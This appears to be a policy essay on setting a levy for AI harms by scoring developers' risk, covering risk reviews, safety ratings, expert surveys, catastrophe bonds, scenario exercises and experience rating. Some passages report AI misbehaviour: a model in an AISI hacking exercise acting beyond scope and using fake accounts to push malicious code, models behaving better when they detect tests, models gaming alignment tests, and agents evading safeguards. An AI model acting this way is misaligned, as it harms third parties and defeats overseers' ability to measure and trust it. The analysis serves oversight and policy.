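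METR has also examined how Anthropic judges its own risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) deals at length with misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It makes eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that Anthropic's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the misalignment that remains. It concludes that the risk is "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

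Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

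This kind of agreement is weak evidence for a levy-setter. Suppose the fund starts out thinking that D is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. D's own assessment would find low risk 95 percent of the time if D were safe, and 70 percent of the time if it were dangerous. A finding of low risk would raise the chance that D is safe from 50 percent to only 58 percent. And if D is safe only because its models are not yet capable enough to do much damage, the finding no longer applies once D trains a more capable one.

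The word "low" is also too vague to base a charge on. Many people would call yearly chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 both low, but for a $100 billion accident, the first means $100 million of expected harm a year and the second means $10 million.

The October review was itself "relatively lightweight". Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, although it made no redactions. METR's other reviews of Anthropic are similarly mixed:

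- Early in 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found parts of the argument weak and relied partly on several weeks of use without a major incident.
- METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research.
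- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from such automation had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

### Comparing one developer with another

To divide a levy among four companies, the fund needs the same measurements from all of them, taken at about the same time, so even an excellent review of D alone would not be enough. The closest example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. It assessed the risk that AI agents used inside those companies might escape the companies' control, so it would be of little use for dividing the cost of fraud or bad medical advice.

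Published safety ratings are broader. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and both Meta and xAI a D. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated the same companies' risk management that month and gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. Of these five, both ratings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but Meta tied for last in the Index and came third in SaferAI's ratings.

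The raters rely heavily on the same published documents, so agreement between such ratings is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. A company that publishes its policies can score better than an equally careful one that keeps them private. Letter grades also don't measure how much harm to expect, so a fund couldn't tell from them whether a D company causes twice as much harm per unit as a C+ company or ten times as much.

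### How good measurements go bad

Models may behave better when they can tell they are being tested. In 9 of 43 runs of one AISI hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In one run, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

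Newer models did better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). D's levy should fall if training made its models safer, but stay the same if they have only learned to recognise tests. An assessor could check records of ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. That would mean reading customers' conversations or trusting D's software to summarise them, and the worst failures may be too rare to appear in a sample.

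Charging for risk would also make developers less willing to disclose it. If D reported a weakness that raised its score from 3.0 to 4.0, its levy would rise by $36 million a year. If the fund had a one-in-four chance of discovering the weakness itself, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $145 million for disclosure to cost D less than hiding it.

Developers already withhold a good deal of information when no levy is at stake. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster, which may well be true.

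A developer can also mislead people with literally correct statements. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it thought a figure above 2 was plausible. Anthropic also thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible. But a fund that raised D's score when a result exceeded a fixed figure could expect D to report many results just below that figure.

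The third danger is that developers learn to pass the test without reducing the risk, which a levy would make more profitable. OpenAI checks Astra against jailbreaks it found in earlier testing, which is sensible, but a model can learn to resist those and remain vulnerable to new ones. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds it hard to tell whether developers' training has simply taught models to game tests of alignment.

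Tests become less useful over time even if nobody cheats. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software flaws, but only 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months (noze's *GPT-6 Astra*). The fund would need to keep its tests secret and replace them often. But the same model fails more often on a harder test, so replacing a test could raise D's score even if D's safeguards had not changed. The assessor could run the old and new tests on the same models for one period and use the results to convert one scale into the other.

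### Who should do the scoring

The fund could leave the scores to a regulator. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) summarises the usual objection, that officials understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them and cannot write rules fast enough to keep up. AISI partly answers this objection, because it designed a test that one generation of models failed and measured the next generation within months. But AISI has mainly shown that a government can measure what models can do. Judging how well a company is run requires access to its staff and records, and every developer would lobby over a score worth tens of millions of dollars.

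Several American bills would use private verifiers instead. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a company in court. California's SB 813, which failed, would have gone further by shielding certified developers from some lawsuits.

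Under these plans the developer would usually choose and pay its own verifier. Weil, a law professor, compares such verifiers to the credit-rating agencies that gave high ratings to bad securities before 2008 because the sellers could take their business elsewhere. Supporters reply that the government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. But officials would need expertise to tell which verifiers are lenient, and the reason for using verifiers was that officials were thought to lack that expertise.

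The fund can deal with much of this by paying the verifiers itself. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment there in which some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central pool and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions. The fund could assign verifiers to A, B, C and D in the same way.

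The fund could easily afford assessors. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about eleven weeks, including about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, about ten people could study four developers four times a year. A full risk score would cover many more questions, but even a hundred assessors would cost a small fraction of a $1 billion fund.

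Finding independent assessors may be harder. METR took no payment from Anthropic for that study, but Gyges (2026) still objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and no longer has a veto over the risk analysis they publish. A law could remove the objection about authority by giving the fund's assessors a right of entry, but it couldn't create a large supply of experts without social ties to the companies.

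Weil would give the job to insurers. Each developer would have to buy liability cover, and insurers would have a reason to price the risk accurately, because they would lose money on claims if they charged too little and lose customers if they charged too much. An insurer could hire the same experts a verifier would, and the government would only have to set the amount of cover and check that insurers could pay. Weil points out that Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, began in 1894 backed by fire insurers who needed to know which electrical equipment was dangerous. A fund could base its scores on the premiums. If C's insurer charged twice the average price per unit of volume for the same cover, C's score would be 2.0.

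But a premium reflects only what the insurer might have to pay. Suppose D has $1 billion of cover and a 1-in-25 chance each year of causing a $100 billion grid failure. That risk adds $40 million a year to the insurer's expected claims and $4 billion to society's expected harm, so the insurer has little reason to study it closely. Weil accepts that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks. He would make insurers publish their assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep some public oversight.

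This matters less for a pot that covers only ordinary claims. The shortage of AI insurance is a more immediate obstacle. Weil answers that insurers charged cautious prices to cover satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. Insurers can therefore sell cover without much data, but if they add the same large margin to every developer's premium because they can't tell which developers are riskier, the premiums won't help the fund compare the developers' risk.

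The fund collects $1 billion whether D's score is 1 or 6, so its income doesn't depend on the score. D's competitors have money at stake, since A would save $40 million if the fund raised D's score from 3.0 to 6.0. The fund could let A submit evidence about D's public models, provided that an assessor could repeat A's test and that A paid for checking any accusations that proved false.

On balance, the fund should hire and assign the assessors, who should have a legal right to inspect the developers. Insurers' premiums would be a useful check on the scores for ordinary claims once insurers sell enough cover that mispricing it would lose them significant money.

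### What to charge while the score is in doubt

Some doubt will remain after this work, but the fund still has to bill D. The amount it chooses affects the other developers too.

| D's score | A pays ($m) | B pays ($m) | C pays ($m) | D pays ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 381 | 286 | 286 | 48 |
| 3 | 348 | 261 | 261 | 130 |
| 6 | 308 | 231 | 231 | 231 |

Defaulting to the middle of the range, 3.5, could reward D for withholding evidence. D would pay $149 million at that score. If it has private evidence that its true score is 5, it should pay $200 million, so keeping quiet saves it $51 million, which its competitors have to cover.

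A default of 6 reverses the incentive. D would owe $231 million until it produced evidence, so it would save $31 million by proving its score was 5, and $140 million by proving it was 2. Weil expects insurers to create a similar incentive by charging more when a system is hard to evaluate, which he calls a tax on opacity.

A high default could penalize D for lacking evidence that it may be unable to produce. Cotra observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. If D opened all its records and the range was still 1 to 6, a default of 6 would charge D for uncertainty that the science cannot yet resolve. New developers would suffer most because they have the shortest records. A, B and C would pay less while the doubt lasted, so they would have no financial reason to want better tests of D's models.

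The fund should therefore base the charge on why the score is uncertain. If D refuses a test or withholds records, it should pay at the top of the range. If it cooperates fully and the evidence is still unclear, it should pay at the middle. D would then save $82 million by cooperating, even before anyone knew whether its models were safe. It would lose this saving if the records showed that its true score was 6. A developer that expected this might still refuse, but it would already be paying the right amount.

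## Using expert estimates and market prices for harms that have not happened

Tests and inspections can help a fund compare developers on ordinary claims, but they can't establish that developer D has a 1-in-25 chance each year of causing a $100 billion grid failure. All of D's $4 billion in expected annual harm depends on that probability. No AI accident on that scale has happened, so the probability has to come from someone's judgment or a market price.

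Insurers often estimate how often an event happens by dividing the number of past events by the number of years. With no past events, this estimate is zero, however dangerous the industry is. Waiting for more data doesn't help much. Even if D's true chance of an accident is 1 in 25 each year, there is a 66 percent chance that ten years will pass without one.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can put a probability on a disaster that nobody has imagined. People also tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen.

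### A fee based on a survey

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program. Developers would pay the government a compulsory fee for each large training run, and the government would be the insurer of last resort. Trout would spend the fees on public programmes such as safety research instead of saving them for victims, so the proposal is not quite a compensation fund, but a compensation fund could set its charges in the same way.

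The fee would depend on effective computation, which is the number of operations in the training run multiplied by a factor for how efficient training methods have become. If methods are three times as efficient as in a base year, a run of 10²⁶ operations counts as 3 × 10²⁶. A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do. The probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts and developers, who would estimate, for example, how likely a model trained with a given amount of computation is to cause a disaster within a given time. A developer that skipped a survey could not train a new frontier model until it had taken part in the next survey.

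If experts estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster from a model of D's size, the fee would be $100 million.

Honest answers are hard to get because nobody can check them if the disaster never happens. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for scoring answers that can't be verified. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduced the method.

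### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, use this version of the formula:

score = ln(*x*/*y*) + [*x*₁ ln(*p*₁/*x*₁) + *x*₂ ln(*p*₂/*x*₂) + …]

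Here *x* is the share of people who gave the respondent's answer, and *y* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The part in brackets compares the respondent's prediction *p* with the actual share for each possible answer. It is zero if every prediction is correct and negative otherwise.

Suppose the fund asks 100 experts whether D's chance of causing a $100 billion disaster next year is above 1 percent. Thirty say yes, and each of them predicts that 35 percent of the group will say yes. The other 70 say no and predict that 15 percent will say yes.

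| | Experts who say yes | Experts who say no |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 30% | 70% |
| Group's average prediction of that share | 19.3% | 78.4% |
| Score for the answer | +0.44 | −0.11 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Total | +0.43 | −0.19 |

At $10,000 a point, each expert who said yes would receive about $4,300 and each who said no would lose about $1,900. The gains and losses cancel out, so the fund could also pay each expert a flat fee to ensure that nobody loses money by taking part.

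Each expert, including those who said no, expects to score best by answering honestly. An expert who thinks the risk is low takes her own view as evidence of what others think, so she expects only 15 percent to say yes. She also knows that colleagues who see a high risk will predict a larger share, so she expects the group's average prediction to be about 17 percent. If she is right, "yes" will be less common than predicted and score −0.13, while "no" will score +0.04. By the same reasoning, an expert who thinks the risk is high expects "yes" to score +0.55 and "no" to score −0.17.

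If nearly every expert sincerely but wrongly believes that D is safe, the method will not reveal that D is dangerous. It rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, and the scores don't depend on whether the disaster happens.

### Developers who understate the risk

A developer can easily save more from a lower fee than it would earn for an honest estimate. Suppose the fund averages the probabilities given by 200 respondents, and D reports zero for its own model when it believes 4 percent. The average falls by 0.02 percentage points, which cuts D's charge for a $100 billion disaster by $20 million. The reward for honesty would have to be thousands of times larger than the experts' payments to offset that saving.

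Trout suggests either raising the rewards sharply or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The second option is much cheaper, but it leaves A, B and C free to exaggerate D's risk. Trout welcomes this rivalry because it makes it harder for developers to agree to understate everyone's risk. In a fund with a fixed pot, though, exaggerating D's risk would also cut A's own charge. Trout would also have independent experts far outnumber developers. Using the median answer instead of the average would further limit how much any one respondent could shift the estimate.

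Collusion is harder to prevent. Respondents do best by answering honestly only if they expect most other respondents to be honest, and *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) acknowledges that the method has other equilibria. If all the respondents agreed on a false answer, they could not make money from the survey as a group, because the scores add up to zero, but the developers among them would still get lower fees.

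Trout would fine colluders heavily, reward whistleblowers and ban participants from polling experts just before the survey. The ban matters because the method works only if participants predict the answers from their own private views. The ban would be hard to enforce among AI researchers, who publish their estimates of the risk of disaster and read one another's.

### What the experiments found

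Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which names and terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. Without special incentives, people claimed to recognise 20 percent of the invented items. When Weaver and Prelec paid 10 cents for each item people said they recognised, the figure rose to 42 percent. When they also offered $25 to the third of participants with the best truth-serum scores, it fell to 14 percent.

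Frank and colleagues had nearly 4,000 people flip coins and paid them a cent for every head they reported. The ordinary group reported 43 percent tails and the truth serum group 47 percent, against the 50 percent expected from honest reports, so the method removed a little over half of the apparent cheating. But participants never saw how their answers scored, and Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of a lie-detecting algorithm may have been enough to produce the effect. They also warn that nobody had yet tested the method on respondents with opposed interests, as A and D would have in a survey about D's risk.

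Other results conflict. *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) surveyed over 2,000 psychologists and found that incentives for truth telling increased admissions of bad practice. *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) tested the method with 877 people. Neville and Williams expected it to make people more willing to agree with socially undesirable statements, such as that some groups are inferior, but average agreement fell from 25 to about 23 on a scale from 10 to 50. They may have misjudged which answers people found embarrassing, but an earlier study that also fixed its methods in advance found no benefit either. Lehmann (2024) reviewed the evidence on this family of methods and called it "limited and generally weak".

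In all of these experiments, people answered questions about their own knowledge, behaviour or attitudes, and the stakes were small. People surveyed about AI disasters would have to make forecasts, with millions of dollars depending on their answers. The fund would also have to explain its formula to the companies it charged, whereas experimenters often keep theirs secret. *Belief Elicitation* reports a test of a different payment rule in which explaining the incentives led to error rates above 40 percent, and only 15 percent of people consistently told the truth.

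### Whether Trout's fee would reward care

Trout criticises the old American fee for nuclear indemnity, which was a plant's maximum power multiplied by a fixed number. An operator could lower it only by building a smaller plant. His own fee has a similar weakness if the survey covers only computation, because a developer could then lower it only by using less computation.

Suppose A, B, C and D all train models of the same size, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and each pays $100 million. D then halves its own risk, preventing $50 million of expected harm. If the experts notice, their risk estimate for models of that size falls by an eighth, and all four fees drop to $87.5 million. D saves $12.5 million, a quarter of the expected harm it prevented, and each competitor saves the same amount without doing anything. D could lower its fee more reliably by training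 a smaller model than by making its model safer.

Trout mentions individualised fees, and the survey could ask about each developer by name. This would reward developers for taking care, but the independent experts would know little about D's safeguards beyond what D had published, so the fund would have to show them its assessors' findings before they answered. Trout also hopes the survey will be cheaper than inspections and will let developers reveal what their secrets imply about risk without disclosing them. But D has the most useful secrets about itself, and the fund would ignore D's answer.

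### Catastrophe bonds

Investors who misjudge a risk can lose their own money, so they have a stronger reason to be accurate than most survey respondents do. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes using these bonds for frontier AI risks.

Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined disaster happened, the company would use some or all of the money for compensation, and the investors would lose that amount. Otherwise, they would get their money back when the bond ended. Each developer's coupon would have a base rate plus a surcharge tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices.

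The contract has to define the disaster, and the proposal considers these triggers:

- A court award of damages is accurate, but victims could wait years for their money.
- A measurable event, such as an AI gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission, would allow quick payment, but the event might not match the harm.
- A total for AI-related losses across the industry avoids disputes over who was responsible, but it weakens each developer's incentive because they share the cost of one another's failures.

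A bond could combine the first two by setting money aside when the event happens and paying it out after a court confirms liability.

The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want another four to six times that amount because the risk is so uncertain, making the coupon 10 to 14 percent. If five developers paid $10 million a year each, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most half a percent of the loss from D's grid failure. The proposal suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would still cover at most 5 percent of that loss.

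The bonds would also do little to encourage safety at first. If D had $100 million of cover, cutting its coupon from 14 to 10 percent would save it $4 million a year, far too little to pay for the $2 billion safeguard that would prevent the grid failure.

### Whether investors could price what assessors cannot

Under the proposal's formula, a bond's coupon combines the loss investors expect with the extra return they want, so the same coupon can reflect different levels of risk. A 12 percent coupon could mean that investors expect to lose 2 percent a year and want an extra 10 percent, or that they expect to lose 4 percent and want an extra 8 percent. For catastrophe bonds, the extra return has historically been about two to five times the expected loss, so the price alone would leave the fund with risk estimates that differ by a factor of two.

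Investors usually want a higher multiple for risks they understand poorly, which makes developers harder to compare. If the basic coupon were 6 percent for A and 18 percent for D, D's bond would be three times as risky only if investors demanded the same multiple from both. D might pay more only because it is new or secretive. Investors would also want extra because an AI disaster would probably push down the technology shares they own. Like an insurance premium, a bond's price reflects little of the harm beyond the amount covered.

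Investors don't have much private information about developers either. The surcharge comes from the index, which would draw on evaluators such as METR and AISI, and the fund can use their evidence directly. If that evidence leaves D's risk score somewhere between 1 and 6, tying a coupon to the score doesn't narrow the range.

Investors in natural-disaster risk depend on catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible events and estimate the damage from each. Green (2026) reports in *Cat losses topped $100 billion six years running. Who checks the models?* that insurers and brokers still rely on outside specialists to explain even these models, at rising cost. Modellers are now adapting their methods to war, Naik (2026) reports in *Wall Street Is Gaining Access to New Catastrophe Models*. War, like AI misuse, depends on people's decisions, but modellers have centuries of wars to learn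 from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists catastrophe modelling among eight things insurers still need before they can cover AI agents on a large scale.

Developers would also be tempted to manipulate bond prices if the levy followed them, so the fund should not tie a large levy to the price of a small bond. Suppose investors want 18 percent on D's $100 million bond, but a friendly company agrees to buy it at 6 percent. The favour is worth $12 million a year. If the fund then cut D's $4 billion catastrophe charge in proportion to the interest rate, D would save about $2.7 billion and could easily repay the company.

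Prices could still be a useful warning. If bonds for all the developers were trading and the price of D's suddenly fell, investors might have learned something the assessors had missed. According to the proposal, a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would also be informative, because it might mean the risk is higher than developers assume. But it might equally mean that investors don't trust the trigger.

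### Scenario exercises

Each year, the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and asks insurers to estimate what they would lose. It does this as part of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, created after the September 11 attacks, under which the government shares the largest insured losses from terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

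The scenarios are specific. One gives the street corner in Atlanta where a car bomb explodes, the amounts of explosive and radioactive caesium, and the wind direction. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond. A contractor combines their answers and removes the insurers' names before the Treasury sees the answers.

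The federal terrorism insurance programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year to run. An AI version could not rely on the programme lasting, because Congress had still not renewed it in September (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*).

Insurers estimate what they would pay under the policies they have sold, so using the same method for AI would produce figures that are too low. An insurer whose policies exclude AI could correctly estimate that it would lose nothing, even if its customers lost billions. Estimates of AI harm should cover the total harm, including uninsured losses.

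The terrorism exercise also estimates only the cost of an attack, not its probability. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues add the probability. One team writes a detailed story of a disaster, and a separate group of underwriters estimates its yearly probability and cost, so that the people who invent the disaster don't decide how likely it is. The organisers then publish the results and repeat the process with a new story.

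The fund could add up the expected harm from all the scenarios. Suppose the underwriters give the grid failure a 1-in-25 annual chance and a cost of $100 billion, and a worldwide cloud outage a 1-in-20 annual chance and a cost of $20 billion. Together they add $5 billion a year in expected harm, all of which an analyst who looked only at past losses would miss. The scenarios must not overlap. If the grid failure caused the cloud outage, adding the two would count some of the harm twice.

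The underwriters have no real disaster to check their figures against. The mathematical model in *Dark Speculation* assumes their errors average out to zero, so the total is less precise but not too high or too low on average. That seems optimistic, because underwriters trained in the same methods could all make the same mistake. After writing many scenarios, people may also become too confident they have thought of everything.

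Some critics worry that imagining AI disasters would spread panic. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit reply that asking underwriters for numbers would give less weight to the least plausible stories. They concede that an AI disaster might set off others around the world and exceed anything in the terrorism exercises.

### Comparing the three methods

| | Truth-serum survey | Catastrophe bonds | Scenario exercise |
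|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | Probability | Price of limited cover | Cost, plus probability if officials request it |
| Yearly expense | Rewards for respondents; Trout gives no figure | 10–14% of the cover | $4–7 million for the terrorism programme |
| Main way to manipulate it | Developers understate their own risk, exaggerate their rivals' or collude | Friendly buyers accept a low coupon | Lobbying over which scenarios to use |
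| Separates developers of equal size | Only if it asks about each by name | Only with separate bonds or a reliable index | Only if the scenarios use facts about each developer |

The basic scenario exercise produces only a total for the whole industry. A bond that pays out on industry-wide losses does the same, unless the index adds a surcharge for each developer. A survey about computation distinguishes large training runs from small ones but doesn't show which developers are careful.

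An industry total is still useful because the fund has to decide how much to collect for catastrophes before it can divide that amount among developers. The scenario exercise is the best of the three for estimating this total because it is cheap and developers don't supply the answers. Insurers might exaggerate the risk to win government support, but they gain little from making D look safer than A.

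### From an industry total to each developer's share

Scenarios can also help divide the total among developers if the writers break each story into steps. *Dark Speculation* recommends stories with a point where a different action by a person or a machine would have prevented the disaster. The fund could then use each developer's failure rate at that point to set its share.

Suppose the grid fails only if an agent attempts a dangerous action, its safeguards fail, and the power company's staff don't stop it in time. For D, the underwriters put the yearly chance of an attempt at 20 percent, the chance that the safeguards then fail at 40 percent, and the chance that the staff then don't stop it in time at 50 percent. Multiplying these gives a yearly chance of 4 percent, or 1 in 25. If A's agents do the same work but their safeguards fail only 10 percent of the time, A's chance is 1 percent.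 If the failure would cost $100 billion, D's expected harm is $4 billion a year and A's is $1 billion.

Assessors' tests could supply the failure rates for the safeguards, and underwriters could estimate the rest. D would also know that it could lower its charge by improving its safeguards, since halving their failure rate would reduce its expected harm by $2 billion.

One bad estimate can make the whole calculation wrong, and ordinary tests may give a failure rate that is too low. An agent capable of planning an attack on a power grid may also be unusually good at evading safeguards. If D's safeguards failed 80 percent of the time against such an agent, D's expected harm would be $8 billion. Assessors would therefore have to test the safeguards against an agent that was actively trying to evade them.

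## Adjusting the levy to each developer's claims record

The fund can use tests, inspections and expert estimates to predict how much harm a developer will cause. Once it has paid claims for a year or two, it can also look at how much harm the developer has caused. Suppose D's volume and risk score implied $130 million of claims last year, but D's victims received $391 million. D may have been unlucky, or its risk score of 3.0 may be too low.

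Insurers allow for both possibilities through experience rating, which raises or lowers a payer's charge according to its own record of claims. In its simplest form, the fund multiplies each developer's charge by:

1 + *Z* × (actual claims / expected claims − 1)

Here *Z* is the credibility, the weight between 0 and 1 that the fund gives to the developer's own record. D's claims were three times what the fund expected, so its charge stays the same if *Z* is 0, is multiplied by 1.4 if *Z* is 0.2, and triples if *Z* is 1.

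### How workers' compensation does it

Nearly every US state requires employers to buy insurance that pays workers who are hurt on the job, regardless of fault. The insurer multiplies the employer's payroll by a rate for the type of work, so a roofing company pays far more per dollar of wages than a law firm. It then adjusts the result for the employer's claims record. *Basics of Experience Rating* (2020), from NCCI, the organisation that rates employers in most states, counts 740,000 employers with premiums large enough to be rated in 2019. The rating compares an employer's actual losses, including both what insurers have paid and what they have set aside for open claims, with the losses expected for its payroll and type of work.

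NCCI divides every claim at a fixed amount, called the split point. The rating counts the part below it, the primary loss, in full and the part above it, the excess loss, only partly. Actuaries believe that primary losses predict future claims better than excess losses do, according to Claims Journal's *New Workers' Comp Rating Formula Adjustments Increases Predictive Power* (2013). An employer can do a lot to reduce how often its workers fall off ladders, but whether a fall causes a bruise or a broken back is largely a matter of luck.

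NCRB, the rating bureau for North Carolina, uses this formula:

multiplier = [*Aₚ* + *H* + *W* × *Aₑ* + (1 − *W*) × *Eₑ*] / [*Eₚ* + *H* + *W* × *Eₑ* + (1 − *W*) × *Eₑ*]

*Aₚ* and *Aₑ* are the employer's actual primary and excess losses, and *Eₚ* and *Eₑ* are the expected ones. *W* is the weight on excess losses. *H*, called the ballast, is added to both the numerator and the denominator to pull the result toward 1.

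Suppose two employers each have expected losses of $200,000, of which $80,000 is primary. The split point is $17,000, *W* is 0.2 and *H* is $50,000. Each employer's actual claims also total $200,000. One employer's claims come from a single injury. Its multiplier is 0.80, so it pays a fifth less than the average for its kind of work. The other has ten injuries that cost $20,000 each, and its multiplier is 1.29.

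WCIRB, California's rating bureau, explains that a simple ratio of actual to expected losses would treat small businesses unfairly. A bakery that expects one injury in ten years would have a ratio of 10 after a single accident. The ballast and the low weight on excess losses keep its premium from rising tenfold.

An AI fund could use the same split, but it should group claims that have the same cause and apply the split point to each group. Most workplace injuries happen separately, whereas one flaw in D's model could harm 5,000 customers in a week. If the fund counted 5,000 small claims, D would appear to have frequent accidents when it had only one. Grouping would give D a reason to argue that unrelated claims shared a cause, so an assessor would have to decide which claims do.

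The split point also needs regular updating. For years NCCI kept it fixed while medical costs rose, so a growing part of each claim counted as excess. By 2013 the ratings gave careful employers too little credit and careless ones too small a penalty. Claims Journal reports that NCCI raised the split point to $10,000 that year, with plans to increase it to about $17,000 by 2015.

### Whether it prevents injuries

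An employer can lower its premium by preventing injuries, but also by discouraging injured workers from claiming or by getting their claims rejected. Researchers have found evidence of all three.

Deaths provide the best evidence of a real effect on safety, because employers can rarely hide them. Around 1990 the economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi compared death rates among workers whose states paid different levels of benefits. They estimated that without workers' compensation, deaths at work would be about a fifth to a third more common. Other differences between the states could explain part of that, and the estimate covers the whole system, not experience rating alone. Bruce and Atkins (1993) studied experience rating more directly and found that deaths in Ontario's forestry and construction industries fell after the province introduced it in those industries in 1984.

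The gains look smaller for less serious injuries. Neuhauser, Seabury and Mendeloff followed small Californian employers as they crossed the premium threshold at which experience rating begins, and found that claims fell by somewhat less than a tenth. The drop could reflect fewer injuries or fewer reports. Tompa, Trevithick and McLeod (2007) reviewed the research and judged the evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries to be "moderate".

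Employers often respond by both improving safety and managing claims more actively. Thomason and Pozzebon (2002) surveyed companies in Quebec and found that those with more at stake put more effort into both. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal programmes, surveyed doctors and nurses who treat workplace injuries. More than a third said they had felt pressure to undertreat workers so that injuries would not have to be recorded. The cost of workers' compensation was one of several motives. The law professor Harry Arthurs, who reviewed Ontario's scheme in 2012, advised the province to give up experience rating unless it was prepared to police claim suppression.

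A developer has less power than an employer over the people it harms, because most of them don't work for it and can't lose their jobs for claiming. But it has more control over the evidence. A roofer knows that he fell, while someone who finds their bank account emptied may need the developer's records to prove that an AI agent did it. An AI fund should expect developers to spend more on contesting claims as their credibility weight rises, and it should decide claims itself instead of leaving victims to argue with the developer.

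American unemployment insurance caps this kind of adjustment, known as experience rating. States charge employers a payroll tax that rises as more of their former workers claim benefits, up to a maximum rate. An employer already at the maximum pays nothing extra for the next layoff, so other employers bear the cost. Robert Topel (1983) estimated that these uncharged costs accounted for about 30 percent of unemployment from temporary layoffs. Anderson and Meyer (2000) found that after Washington State switched from a uniform rate to experience rating in 1985, fewer workers claimed benefits and the state denied more of the claims it received.

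If the AI fund capped the multiplier at 1.25, D would pay $163 million instead of $179 million, and further claims would add nothing to its levy. A cap protects a small company from one piece of bad luck, but a low credibility weight already does that without removing the incentive to prevent further claims.

### How much weight a record deserves

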